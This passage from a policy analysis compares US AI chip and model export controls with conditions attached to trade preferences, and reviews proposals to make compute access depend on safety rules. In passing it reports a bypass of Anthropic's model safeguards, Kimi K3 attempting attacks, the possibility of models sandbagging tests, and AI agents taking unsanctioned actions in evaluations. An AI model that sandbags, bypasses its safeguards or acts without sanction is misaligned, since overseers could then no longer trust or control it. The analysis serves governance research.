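| Everyone else outside the allies | A share of a national cap of about 50,000 chips for 2025–27 | An ordinary licence |
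| Buyer from an arms-embargoed country or Macau | Almost nothing | The Bureau presumes refusal |

The allies included Japan, Germany and South Korea. The capped group included Poland, Israel, India and the United Arab Emirates. A national cap of 50,000 chips equalled about 3 per cent of the compute that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Approved companies could build far more, but the Bureau set their allowances about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need.

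To win approval, a data-centre company had to pass a review by several agencies, commit to detailed security guidelines and disclose its dealings with government and military bodies in arms-embargoed countries. If one firm owned the chips and another operated them, both needed approval. For the first time, the Bureau also controlled model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Developers would have needed a licence to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The rule put no new limits on using a model over the internet.

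A government could raise its country's chip cap, up to double, by signing an agreement with Washington. This part of the rule was closest to a trade preference, because a state would change its own policy in return for better access. It also resembled Cambodia's textile quotas, with a basic allowance for everyone and a bonus for doing more. The White House spoke of shared values in developing and using AI, but the policies it listed for these agreements were export control, clean energy and technology security. The Bureau described the required assurance as a commitment to protect the chips.

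The Bureau argued that the rule would help with safety, because releasing the largest clusters and most advanced weights in stages would leave time to understand each generation's risks and develop "safety mitigations" before the technology spread. But this would have worked by slowing other countries down, whether or not they licensed developers or tested models.

Chip companies and several partner governments protested. In May 2025, before exporters had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, and it formally rescinded it in November 2026. Since the caps never applied, no government had to decide whether a larger allowance was worth a change of policy.

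### Deals that bring in money

The Trump administration preferred to bargain with governments one at a time. Its May 2025 agreement with the UAE covered 500,000 chips a year, ten times what the Diffusion Rule's ordinary cap would have allowed over three years. According to the administration's announcement, the UAE promised to align its national security regulations with America's, to prevent diversion, and to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE.

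The US supplied the chips in instalments. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that officials had approved some licences after the Emirates made matching investment plans. In November the Commerce Department allowed G42, an Abu Dhabi company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy chips equivalent to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, provided that both met strict security and reporting requirements. Approving one batch at a time gives a supplier repeated chances to refuse, much as the yearly bonus did in Cambodia. But the ILO published what it found in Cambodia's factories, whereas outsiders can't see the detailed terms of the Gulf licences or check whether the companies have met them.

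The administration charged more directly for permission to sell chips to China. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits on sales to China. It relented in July, and in August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling such chips there. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25 per cent share.

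The new policy became law in January 2026 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials would judge license applications for certain chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. The Federal Register text lists several conditions. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers. Sales to China must not divert foundry capacity from American orders. The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers to keep prohibited users from gaining remote access.

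The revenue share weakens the security conditions that accompany it. A government that collects a quarter of the proceeds gives up revenue each time it refuses a licence, so its own loss from enforcement (L in the model) goes up. The government also has a harder time arguing that a sale is too dangerous to allow if it drops the objection once it is paid.

The American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025, imposes its conditions on American sellers. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications for foreign markets, and the government can support them with loans and diplomacy. Each package must comply with export controls and include measures to secure the models. The programme aims to get other countries to choose American technology over Chinese, so its managers have little reason to impose new regulatory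 duties on customers.

In March 2026, Reuters reported on a draft rule that would have applied the Gulf approach more widely. A foreign buyer seeking 200,000 chips or more would have needed its government to offer either security guarantees or investment in American AI data centres. The draft never took effect.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

Until late 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could legally rent them abroad. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion. Officials concluded then that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and they reaffirmed that view in 2014.

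The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a company to have a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to firms from arms-embargoed countries or Macau. This applies to any firm that is headquartered in one of those places or whose ultimate parent is. The list covers more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

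The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which measures a chip's speed and accounts for the precision of its calculations. At the conversion rate behind the Diffusion Rule's caps, that is roughly 760 chips, less than half of what that rule would have let a small buyer import each year without a licence. An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work across several sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, explains that data centres count together if they are networked to share resources and balance work as one system. The control also applies when a centre starts serving such customers after receiving its chips.

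Operators that already served these customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau will decide applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, because it does not consider them the same kind of threat.

A separate requirement covers chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. The Bureau says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the commerce secretary can add others. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the necessary reports are filed. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly.

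Suppose a Malaysian company and an American cloud provider each plan a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia. The Malaysian company's supplier needs a licence even if every customer will be local. The American provider can import its chips without one, provided it files the reports. If either plans to rent 2,000 chips to a Chinese developer, its supplier needs a licence under the data-centre control. The exemption therefore favours American owners even when both companies serve the same Malaysian customers. It also means that refusing licences to Malaysian firms would not deprive Malaysia of compute, as long as American firms kept building there.

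Under the rule, the Commerce Department will also watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. It may also put foreign companies and people on the Entity List, an export blacklist, or temporarily ban exports to them.

It is less clear how a government can avoid these penalties. The Bureau's summary of the rule doesn't define toleration or set out steps by which one of the five countries could come off the list. Malaysia had already tried to reassure Washington in July 2025, when its trade ministry began requiring permits for the export and transit of American AI chips, days after press reports that the US was drafting restrictions on the country. Sixteen months later, Malaysia was on the list anyway. American officials may have found its enforcement inadequate. But a government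 that can't tell what enforcement would be adequate has less reason to spend money on it, because it can't know how far this would reduce its risk.

### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

All these measures concern chips, but in June 2026 the US government used the same legal powers to cut off access to models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reconstructs the episode from law firms' accounts and other commentary.

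On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the developer Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without a new regulation. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, to any foreign person, including users in allied countries and foreign nationals inside the United States. Reports suggest that officials acted because someone had found a way around the safeguards, which exposed the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write working attack code.

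Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses that had built the models into their daily operations lost access mid-task, usually with no contractual right to compensation.

On 26 June another letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, the more specialised model. Apart from them, only approved American institutions could use it. International access to Fable, the more widely used model, returned on 1 July, 19 days after the first letter, with tighter safeguards.

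Legal commentators described this as the first time export controls had been used to restrict access to a running model, rather than chip shipments or weight transfers. The government published no criteria for the order and at first made no exception for allies. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to frontier models is now a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days.

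The episode is an odd example of conditionality. Nobody had accused France, or any other country whose users lost access, of breaking a commitment. The US government did not tell those countries' governments what to do to get the models back, and nothing in the published account suggests that any foreign government changed a law or a practice. The one clear safety improvement came from the supplying country's own company, Anthropic, which brought Fable back with stronger safeguards. American officials could get this improvement quickly because they were dealing with a single firm under their jurisdiction that was losing customers every day.

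The government has since made this kind of control over American developers more regular. An executive order, also from June 2026, set up a standing process for reviewing frontier models before release. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have accepted government approval of who may use their most advanced systems.

### China's proposed controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A foreign company would therefore need a Chinese licence to install a restricted model in its own data centre, but not to send requests to one on a server in China.

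Technology already public through open-source releases or research papers is exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Preventing misuse is closer to a safety goal than preventing diversion is, but licensing exports for that reason still doesn't require the importing country to regulate its own developers. China could later make such regulation a condition of its licenses.

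### What recipients had to do

The table sorts the American conditions by purpose.

| Measure | Diversion control | Security | Money | Safety obligation on the recipient state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Caps and limits on passing chips on | Standards for approved data centres and stored weights | None | None |
| Gulf deals, 2025 | Alignment with US rules | Requirements for G42 and Humain | Investment in US data centres | None published |
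| Chip sales to China, 2025–26 | Approved buyers, customer screening | None | 15%, later 25% | None |
| AI Exports Program, 2025 | Compliance with export controls | Protection for models in each package | Sales for US companies | None |
| Draft rule, March 2026 | Government guarantees | Government guarantees | Investment in US data centres | None reported |
| Order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Licence for foreign users | None | None | None; the developer tightened its safeguards |
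| Rule of November 2026 | Licences and checks on customers | None | An advantage for US-owned data centres | None |

Most of the obligations fall on companies, which have to identify their customers, trace who owns them, secure buildings and file reports. Governments have had to promise investment, align their export rules with America's or stop tolerating evasion. As published, none of these measures requires a government to license frontier developers, test models before release or report serious AI incidents.

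The closest thing to an exception is an agreement that binds two companies, Microsoft and the Emirati AI developer G42. They signed it when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and had developed it in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Microsoft's announcement said that the agreement covered responsible AI as well as trade and security rules. The text is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether "responsible AI" meant testing dangerous capabilities or something much looser. Either way, the agreement did not oblige the UAE to legislate.

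The US has made AI safety part of some agreements with allies. Its 2025 technology deal with Britain provides for the two governments' AI testing institutes to work together on standards and on understanding the most advanced models. The deal is a non-binding memorandum, though, and Britain did not have to test anything to get chips. It was already among the 18 allies that the Diffusion Rule would have exempted from the caps. When the US paused the deal in December 2025, press reports attributed the pause to trade disputes, including those over Britain's digital services tax and food standards.

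Secret terms in the Gulf agreements could include safety duties, and other governments may have signed little-noticed agreements. But secret duties would be of limited use for spreading safety rules, because other countries could not copy them and independent experts could not check whether the recipient was complying.

US domestic policy helps explain the gap. The United States has no federal law that licenses frontier developers, and the Trump administration has generally argued that AI regulation slows innovation. The US government would therefore be in a weak position to demand that Malaysia or the UAE license developers. The EU can at least point out that its own member states have ratified the conventions it tells GSP+ countries to follow.

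### How readily suppliers use these powers

Governments have been slow to act in trade; the EU has withdrawn preferences over labour or human rights only four times. The US, by contrast, imposed or announced major new AI restrictions at least four times in less than two years: the Diffusion Rule, the licence requirement for the H20, the order to Anthropic and the November 2026 rule. The order to Anthropic applied at once. The November rule took effect three days after the Bureau filed it for public inspection, and Johnson notes that there was no prior notice and comment.

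The difference in speed is partly due to the law. US export control law lets officials impose a licence requirement first and hear complaints afterwards, whereas an EU withdrawal of trade preferences can take up to 18 months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release, states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed the Bureau to issue it. (A recent executive order replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official texts.) A few officials near the president can therefore make policy for the whole world very quickly.

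The supplier's interests matter at least as much. American officials believe that keeping chips from Chinese developers makes the United States safer, whether or not anyone else changes their behaviour. In the model, this means G is large, whereas the EU gains little directly from punishing labour or human-rights abuses.

This makes the AI record weaker evidence for safety conditions than its speed suggests. The US has shown that it will restrict access to protect its own security, but not that it would refuse chips to a friendly country whose testing agency had stopped working, particularly if American companies owned the data centres there. When the November rule threatened those companies' plans in Southeast Asia and Brazil, the government exempted them.

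The comparison also involves different kinds of decision. Withdrawing a trade preference punishes a named state after an inquiry into its conduct. Most of the AI restrictions were changes in general policy, which affected countries that had done nothing wrong as well as those under suspicion. A fair count of how often the US enforces AI conditions would need cases in which a recipient broke a promise and then lost its chips. The public record of the Gulf deals contains no such case so far, but those deals are recent.

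The US has dropped these restrictions quickly. It abandoned the Diffusion Rule after four months, lifted the effective ban on the H20 after three, and restored access to Fable in less than three weeks. Trade penalties have usually lasted years. Quick reversal limits the harm to users and exporters, but it also reduces what a recipient expects to lose. A government that thinks a restriction will last three months may wait for the policy to change, especially if the reform the supplier wants would be costly and permanent.

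The November rule's threat to penalize states that tolerate evasion comes closest to the trade cases, because a government's own conduct would trigger the penalty. One of the listed penalties, import restrictions, would use access to the American market to enforce a condition on chips. The US would have to be willing to bear part of the cost, because Singapore and Malaysia are important suppliers of electronics to American companies. Restricting imports from them would raise costs in the industry that the chip controls are meant to protect.

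## How compute differs from a tariff preference

A tariff preference provides its benefit one shipment at a time. If the EU raises the duty on Cambodian shoes, importers pay more on the next container, and if it then restores the preference, they pay less on the one after that. Chips provide their benefit over years, and a recipient that has them can keep using them whatever the supplier later decides, unless it only rents them. Whether the recipient owns or rents the chips therefore affects most of the terms in the inequality p × V > C.

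| | Tariff preference | Chips the recipient owns | Rented compute or model access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time a supplier needs to end the benefit | Months, under most laws | Immediate for new orders, impossible for delivered chips | Days |
| What the recipient keeps | Nothing on later shipments | Working chips for most of a decade | Its data and whatever it has already built |
| Substitutes | Other export markets | Few at large scale | Good open-weight models for ordinary work |
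| Who loses in the supplier's country | Importers | Chipmakers | Cloud companies and model developers |

### Taking the benefit back

Anthropic's users lost access to their models within days in June 2026, and a cloud company could close an account about as quickly. Suppliers have no comparable way to cut off chips they have already delivered. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, published by the think tank CNAS in 2024, found no widely deployed way to stop someone from using an AI chip after export.

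The chips also last for years. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that big cloud companies retire them after seven to nine years, when most still work. One American research cluster replaced 0.82 per cent of its H100s a year, though that figure is based on only a few failures. France's Jean Zay supercomputer uses its chips heavily for five or six years and then moves them to lighter work for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026).

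At the American cluster's failure rate, a country with 100,000 H100s and no replacements would still have about 96,000 after five years, but they would be worth much less. The rental price of the A100, an older Nvidia chip, has fallen by about 18 per cent a year since 2020. At that rate, a chip keeps 55 per cent of its rental value after three years and 37 per cent after five. Prices don't fall steadily, though. The price of one-year H100 contracts rose by 38 per cent between October 2025 and March 2026, when capacity was short. An embargo would also create a shortage inside the country, which would make the old chips more valuable there.

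Stopping chip deliveries would hurt a frontier developer much sooner than other users. OpenAI's compute grew about seventeenfold in two years. A rival that started with the same amount and received no new chips would end those two years with about 6 per cent of OpenAI's compute. A tax office running a chatbot could keep using the same hardware for years. A cut-off therefore does the most harm to the kind of firm that safety rules are meant for, but only after a delay.

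Ending software support would add some pressure. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, dropped support for Volta chips in August 2025, eight years after they launched. A supplier could end support earlier. The chips would then get no more updates, but the software already installed would keep running.

Morrison Foerster explains that the November 2026 rule also covers chips after delivery, even if their current owner took no part in the original sale. An owner who ignores the rule keeps the chips, so the US would have to detect the breach and refuse the next order or impose another penalty. Model weights are just as hard to recall, and the same rule removed the Diffusion Rule's export classification for them.

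How much a refusal of new orders hurts a recipient depends on how soon its existing chips earn back their purchase price. In Zeoli's example, an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year and $17,800 in its second, so the owner recovered the money in about a year and a half. At the contract rents of September 2026, about $12,000 a year after running costs, it would take more than three years. Either way, a recipient that gets all its chips at once has little left to lose afterwards, while one that expects a delivery every year can always lose the next one.

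### Location checks and chips that need a licence

Engineers could make delivered chips partly revocable. The simplest step is to find out where they are. A trusted server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in China. A slow connection can only make a chip seem further away than it is.

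*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends such timed signals, backed by physical inspections. It describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial" and predicts that the checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. It also warns that the checks have significant shortcomings, which policymakers have given too little attention.

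Accounts conflict on whether chip companies can verify where their chips are. A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require them to do so through signals, inspections or their own statements. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a congressman cosponsoring the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could verify locations, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

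On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use a location tool called Fleet Intelligence if they are based outside the United States. The tool covers just over 100,000 chips so far, compared with the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI alone was using a year earlier.

Knowing a chip's location helps against diversion but does little for safety, because it doesn't reveal who is renting the chip or what they are training. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes going much further, by sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors all data going in and out. This processor could stop the chip from working unless it received an update every three months, say. It could also require a valid licence for any computation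 above a certain size, or set tests during a large training run. With such hardware, a government could make the use of delivered chips depend on continued compliance, much as Cambodia had to earn its quota bonus again each year.

Nobody can buy such chips yet. Petrie and colleagues think some version is feasible but say early ones may have to compromise on security. In April, Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and found that those most needed for verifying treaties were the least mature. A secure way to count a chip's operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to spread widely. If work had begun that month, the technology would be in wide use between late 2031 and 2034. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and someone who controls the chip's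 internal software can access them.

Recipients may also refuse to buy such chips. A government that saw Anthropic's models become unavailable overnight has good reason to avoid hardware that Washington could let lapse. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a group of states could jointly control the rules on the chips. That would reassure buyers, but the United States could no longer use the chips to enforce its conditions unilaterally.

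### Substitutes and the Galileo precedent

A GSP country could not replace the European market, but a country cut off from American compute can look for another supplier. If it needed large numbers of chips, it would find very little supply. Huawei makes only a small fraction as much AI compute as Nvidia, and Chinese developers want Huawei's chips themselves. Smuggling has met part of China's demand, although CSET says that nobody knows the exact volume. Smuggled chips would be a poor basis for a national data-centre programme, which needs maintenance contracts and a steady supply, and which a government usually wants to publicise.

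*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that hardware is no longer a lasting chokepoint. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that released a highly competitive model at much lower cost than its US competitors by using memory better and training on synthetic data. But developers with plenty of chips can use more efficient methods too, and so benefit from both. Chatham House also accepts that export controls have limited Chinese companies' computing resources.

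Models are easier to replace than chips. In July 2026 British and American government testers measured the hacking ability of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Woodward and Rogoyski report that on a simulated company network with 32 steps to full control, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. A country that lost access to American models would therefore fall behind on the hardest tasks, but it would probably notice little difference in translation, office work and much programming.

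A state that switched to a replacement model would still need chips to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each would fill the memory of 35 H100s. A state with a few thousand chips could run dozens of copies, so a ban on further exports would not stop it from using such models. The switch could also reduce safety, because testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

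Europe's satellite navigation system, Galileo, is the usual precedent for the argument that using access as leverage drives recipients to build alternatives. The US military controls GPS, and until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. European governments worried that the US might degrade or deny the signal in a crisis. They approved Galileo's development in 2002 over American objections, and it began offering services in December 2016. Its cost eventually passed €10 billion.

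Europe built Galileo because the United States could cut off its access to GPS, although it had never done so. The United States had stopped degrading the GPS signal two years before Europe decided to build Galileo, and in 2007 it announced that future satellites would lack the ability to degrade it. If compute follows the same pattern, the June 2026 order did lasting damage to American leverage even though access returned in less than three weeks.

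Once Galileo had caught up with GPS, it stayed useful because the accuracy a driver or pilot needs changes slowly. A country trying to replace American compute would lack that advantage. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading-edge AI grows two to three and a half times a year. They conclude that only a handful of states could train frontier models at the leaders' pace, and advise the rest to negotiate guarantees of access, pool regional capacity and keep open-weight models in reserve. For most countries the realistic alternative is a mix of older chips and Chinese models, which would lower V but not bring it near zero.

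### What is at stake and what compliance costs

A national data-centre programme involves far more money than most tariff savings. At Zeoli's figure of $40,000 for an installed H100, the 500,000 chips a year in the UAE's agreement would cost $20 billion, and newer chips cost more. Since a duty saving is pure gain, it is fairer to compare it with the profit from the chips than with their cost. At recent rents, each chip would make a profit of about $5,300 a year after running costs and depreciation, so one year's delivery would make around $2.7 billion a year. All 65 countries in the EU's scheme together save an estimated €5 billion a year in duty.

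That profit may matter less to a government than factory jobs do. Part of it goes to foreign owners, and a finished data centre employs far fewer people than a garment industry like Cambodia's. Many GSP countries also have no plans for a large cluster, so this threat would have no effect on them. It matters a good deal in South-East Asia, where the November rule could end the data-centre boom, according to *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026).

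Compliance should be easy for a country that has no frontier developer. A licensing requirement would give its government almost nothing to do, and would not require a ruler to tolerate an opposition party or prosecute the security forces. Testing could be more sensitive if the government wants powerful models for its army or surveillance.

Even so, few such countries have passed strict rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 countries and the EU, none of which hosts a frontier developer. Sixteen of the 20 have provisions in at least three of the four areas the study covers: risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law, and outside the EU none of these jurisdictions requires developers to have their models evaluated.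 Governments may see little point in regulating companies they cannot license or tax, or they may fear putting off investors.

A supplier could probably get a country to pass a safety law quickly by making it a condition of receiving chips, but the condition is weak because the law affects nobody when the country signs. It starts to constrain anyone only once the cluster is running and a developer has moved in, and by then the chips are in the country and the developer employs local people. In trade, a government that promises labour inspection has factories to inspect from the first day, so the country granting the preference can soon see how it behaves. With compute, a clean record in the early years would be little evidence of how the government will act when a developer wants to skip a test.

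### What an inspector could check

The ILO's monitors in Cambodia had a checklist based largely on national law. They could read the payroll, count the fire exits and talk to workers away from their managers. Frontier developers are far fewer than garment factories, so a small team could visit them all, but it would have much more trouble deciding what counts as a pass.

| Obligation | What an outsider could examine | State of the standard in 2026 |
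|---|---|---|
| Licensing law and a testing body | The statute, the budget, the list of licences | Easy to check, but no agreed model law |
| Reporting large training runs | Chip purchases, power use, cloud records | Numerical thresholds exist but differ, and developers report their own figures |
| Testing models before release | Whether tests took place; the released model itself | No common pass mark |
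| Reporting serious incidents | Reports, compared with incidents known from other sources | The EU and California define the harms differently |
| Tracking chips | Inspections, timed signals | Methods known, but little experience at scale |

Reporting of training runs comes closest to a clear standard because the rules set a numerical threshold. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, while California's law for frontier developers starts at 10<sup>26</sup>. Yet Ansari finds that none of the jurisdictions he examined, including the EU, has an independent technical way to confirm the figures developers report. Cloud companies' billing records could help, and researchers have built software that recognises AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power and network use. The software has worked with cooperative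 operators, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

Outsiders can test a released model quickly. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 came out a week after the model did. But the assessment's overall score for hacking ability rested on one benchmark of 41 tasks, and the testers ran the American models with some safeguards turned off to see the most they could do. Another team could reasonably choose different tasks or leave the safeguards on, and report a different level of danger. A developer might also train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Petrie and colleagues call designing tests that withstand this a very difficult open problem.

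A low number of reported incidents is even harder to interpret, because incidents could go unrecorded if nobody looks for them, as child labour went unrecorded in Cabo Verde's inspections. Schwab and colleagues note that when the UK AI Security Institute looked, it recorded 19 cases of AI agents taking unsanctioned actions against real systems or people in ten evaluation runs. A supplier could require independent testing and compare the results with the developer's reports.

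The testing body's legal powers would be easier to verify than its judgement. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in their sample can act on what they find. A supplier could ask for a statute that lets the body delay a release, and anyone could check whether the country had passed it. The country could still comply only on paper, because the body might never use that power.

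### What refusing would cost the supplier

When the EU withdraws a tariff preference, European importers pay more, but the EU collects the extra duty. When a government refuses to supply chips, by contrast, some of its most valuable companies lose sales. In the UAE's case, $20 billion a year in sales would be at risk at Zeoli's price. Lost sales raise L, the supplier's own loss, and the companies are well placed to lobby against a refusal.

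Scarcity can reduce the loss from refusing a sale almost to nothing. By March 2026, cloud companies had sold out of chips to rent on demand, and while demand exceeds supply, a chipmaker that refuses one buyer can sell the chips to another. A safety condition would therefore be most credible during a shortage. If chips became plentiful, refusing an order would mean losing a sale, and the manufacturer would complain to the government.

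Rivalry with China makes American threats to punish chip diversion more believable, but it weakens threats over safety. A friendly country that loses its chips over poor model testing may turn to Chinese suppliers, which would work against a US goal, stated by the Bureau of Industry and Security, of having the world adopt American technology. A recipient could reasonably expect the US to punish diversion quickly but respond to safety failures with lengthy talks.

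The supplier's own laws matter too. The United States has the chips but no federal licensing law, which weakens any demand that others adopt one. The EU has binding duties for the most powerful models but hosts little compute and makes no leading AI chips.

AI also has no equivalent to the list of international conventions on which GSP+ is based. The nearest candidate is the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, but Schwab and colleagues note that no country from Africa or from South or South-East Asia took part in negotiating it, so the Malaysian and Indonesian governments would see it as other countries' treaty. The US government might do better to start from California's law, which many of the leading American developers already have to follow. It could then ask other countries to accept rules that its own industry has shown it can follow, although Congress might not leave the state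 law in place.

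## Proposals to tie compute access to safety rules

No government has yet made access to chips conditional on AI safety rules, but researchers have proposed several ways to do so. The proposals differ most in what inspectors would judge. In three of them, inspectors would judge how well a country regulates its developers. In two others, they would mainly check the chips, and the buyer's own safety laws would matter much less.

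### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries rather than firms. To be certified, a country would need suitable laws and a regulator able to enforce them. In one version, the country would have to license training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the firms that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Members would refuse to export chips to uncertified countries or to import products that embody AI from those countries. The proposal is modelled on civil aviation, where governments can turn away planes from countries that don't meet the standards set by the ICAO, a UN agency.

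The import ban resembles the Montreal Protocol's ban on products containing ozone-destroying chemicals, but it would be much harder to apply. A chemist can test a refrigerator for the chemicals but not for whether an AI model helped to design it. If China were uncertified, a European company could break the rule by buying software that a supplier had written with a free Chinese model.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that a group of countries commit to regulating their own frontier developers, sharing the benefits of AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keeping chips, cloud computing and dangerous models away from countries outside the group. Members would negotiate common standards and write them into their own laws. Other members and experts from a central organisation would check compliance, and powerful states would contribute findings from their intelligence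 services and police. The group could expel a member that broke the rules, cutting it off from frontier hardware and software.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) borrows from nuclear law. Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids members to export nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons unless international safeguards cover it. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would treat large orders of the most advanced chips the same way. An International AI Agency would set the safeguards and monitor them, and a country that did not meet them would get no more of these chips until it complied.

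Belfield proposes phasing in safety conditions on chip access in four steps. Governments would first give every advanced chip an identity number and record its sales in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies. They would then trace who held each chip and audit sellers at random, and later require security features on the chips. They would withhold chips on safety grounds only in the last phase. The early phases also serve export control, so governments could begin before agreeing on safety standards.

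### Certifying chips

rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, needs no international body. Burga would have cut the AI Diffusion Rule's licence-free allowance for small buyers from about 1,700 chips a year to 200 in places with a high risk of diversion, such as Malaysia and Singapore, but kept the higher limit for chips with a "High Security" certificate. To earn one, a chip company would have to show the US Bureau of Industry and Security that it could verify where the chips were, or that they would work much less well for forbidden uses. The Bureau could revoke the certificate if the protection failed.

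The Diffusion Rule's allowance no longer exists, but the same idea would work with any licensing threshold. The Bureau set a precedent in 2016, when it exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if the sender encrypted it to a strict standard. All the major American cloud companies now offer services that meet that standard. But encryption was already a mature technology, unlike most chip safeguards today. The plan is also aimed at diversion and misuse of the chips, so a country could receive certified chips without passing any safety law.

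*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) gives safety a larger role. Chip companies would gain wider market access by building tamper-resistant monitoring into their products. The chips would keep a signed record of every large training run and report at regular intervals. A multilateral body would set the rules, and regional authorities, perhaps under the African Union or the South-East Asian bloc ASEAN, would verify the records. A violator would first have to fix the problem under closer monitoring. If it did not, it would lose its certification. Participating states could impose export controls for serious or repeated violations.

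| Proposal | Who sets the rule | Who checks | What a violator loses | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | The IAIO, with national regulators | The IAIO checks states; states check firms | Chips and the market for AI products | The IAIO certifies; members restrict trade |
| O'Keefe | Members, by negotiation | The organisation's experts and other members | Frontier chips, cloud computing and models | Members, by expulsion |
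| Belfield | The International AI Agency | The agency, eventually inside data centres | Large orders of advanced chips | Participating states |
| rebuilding.tech | The US government | The Bureau, using chip companies' evidence | The higher import limit | The Bureau |
| Gomes | A multilateral body | The chips' own records and regional authorities | Certification, then chips and shared compute | The body refers cases; states act |

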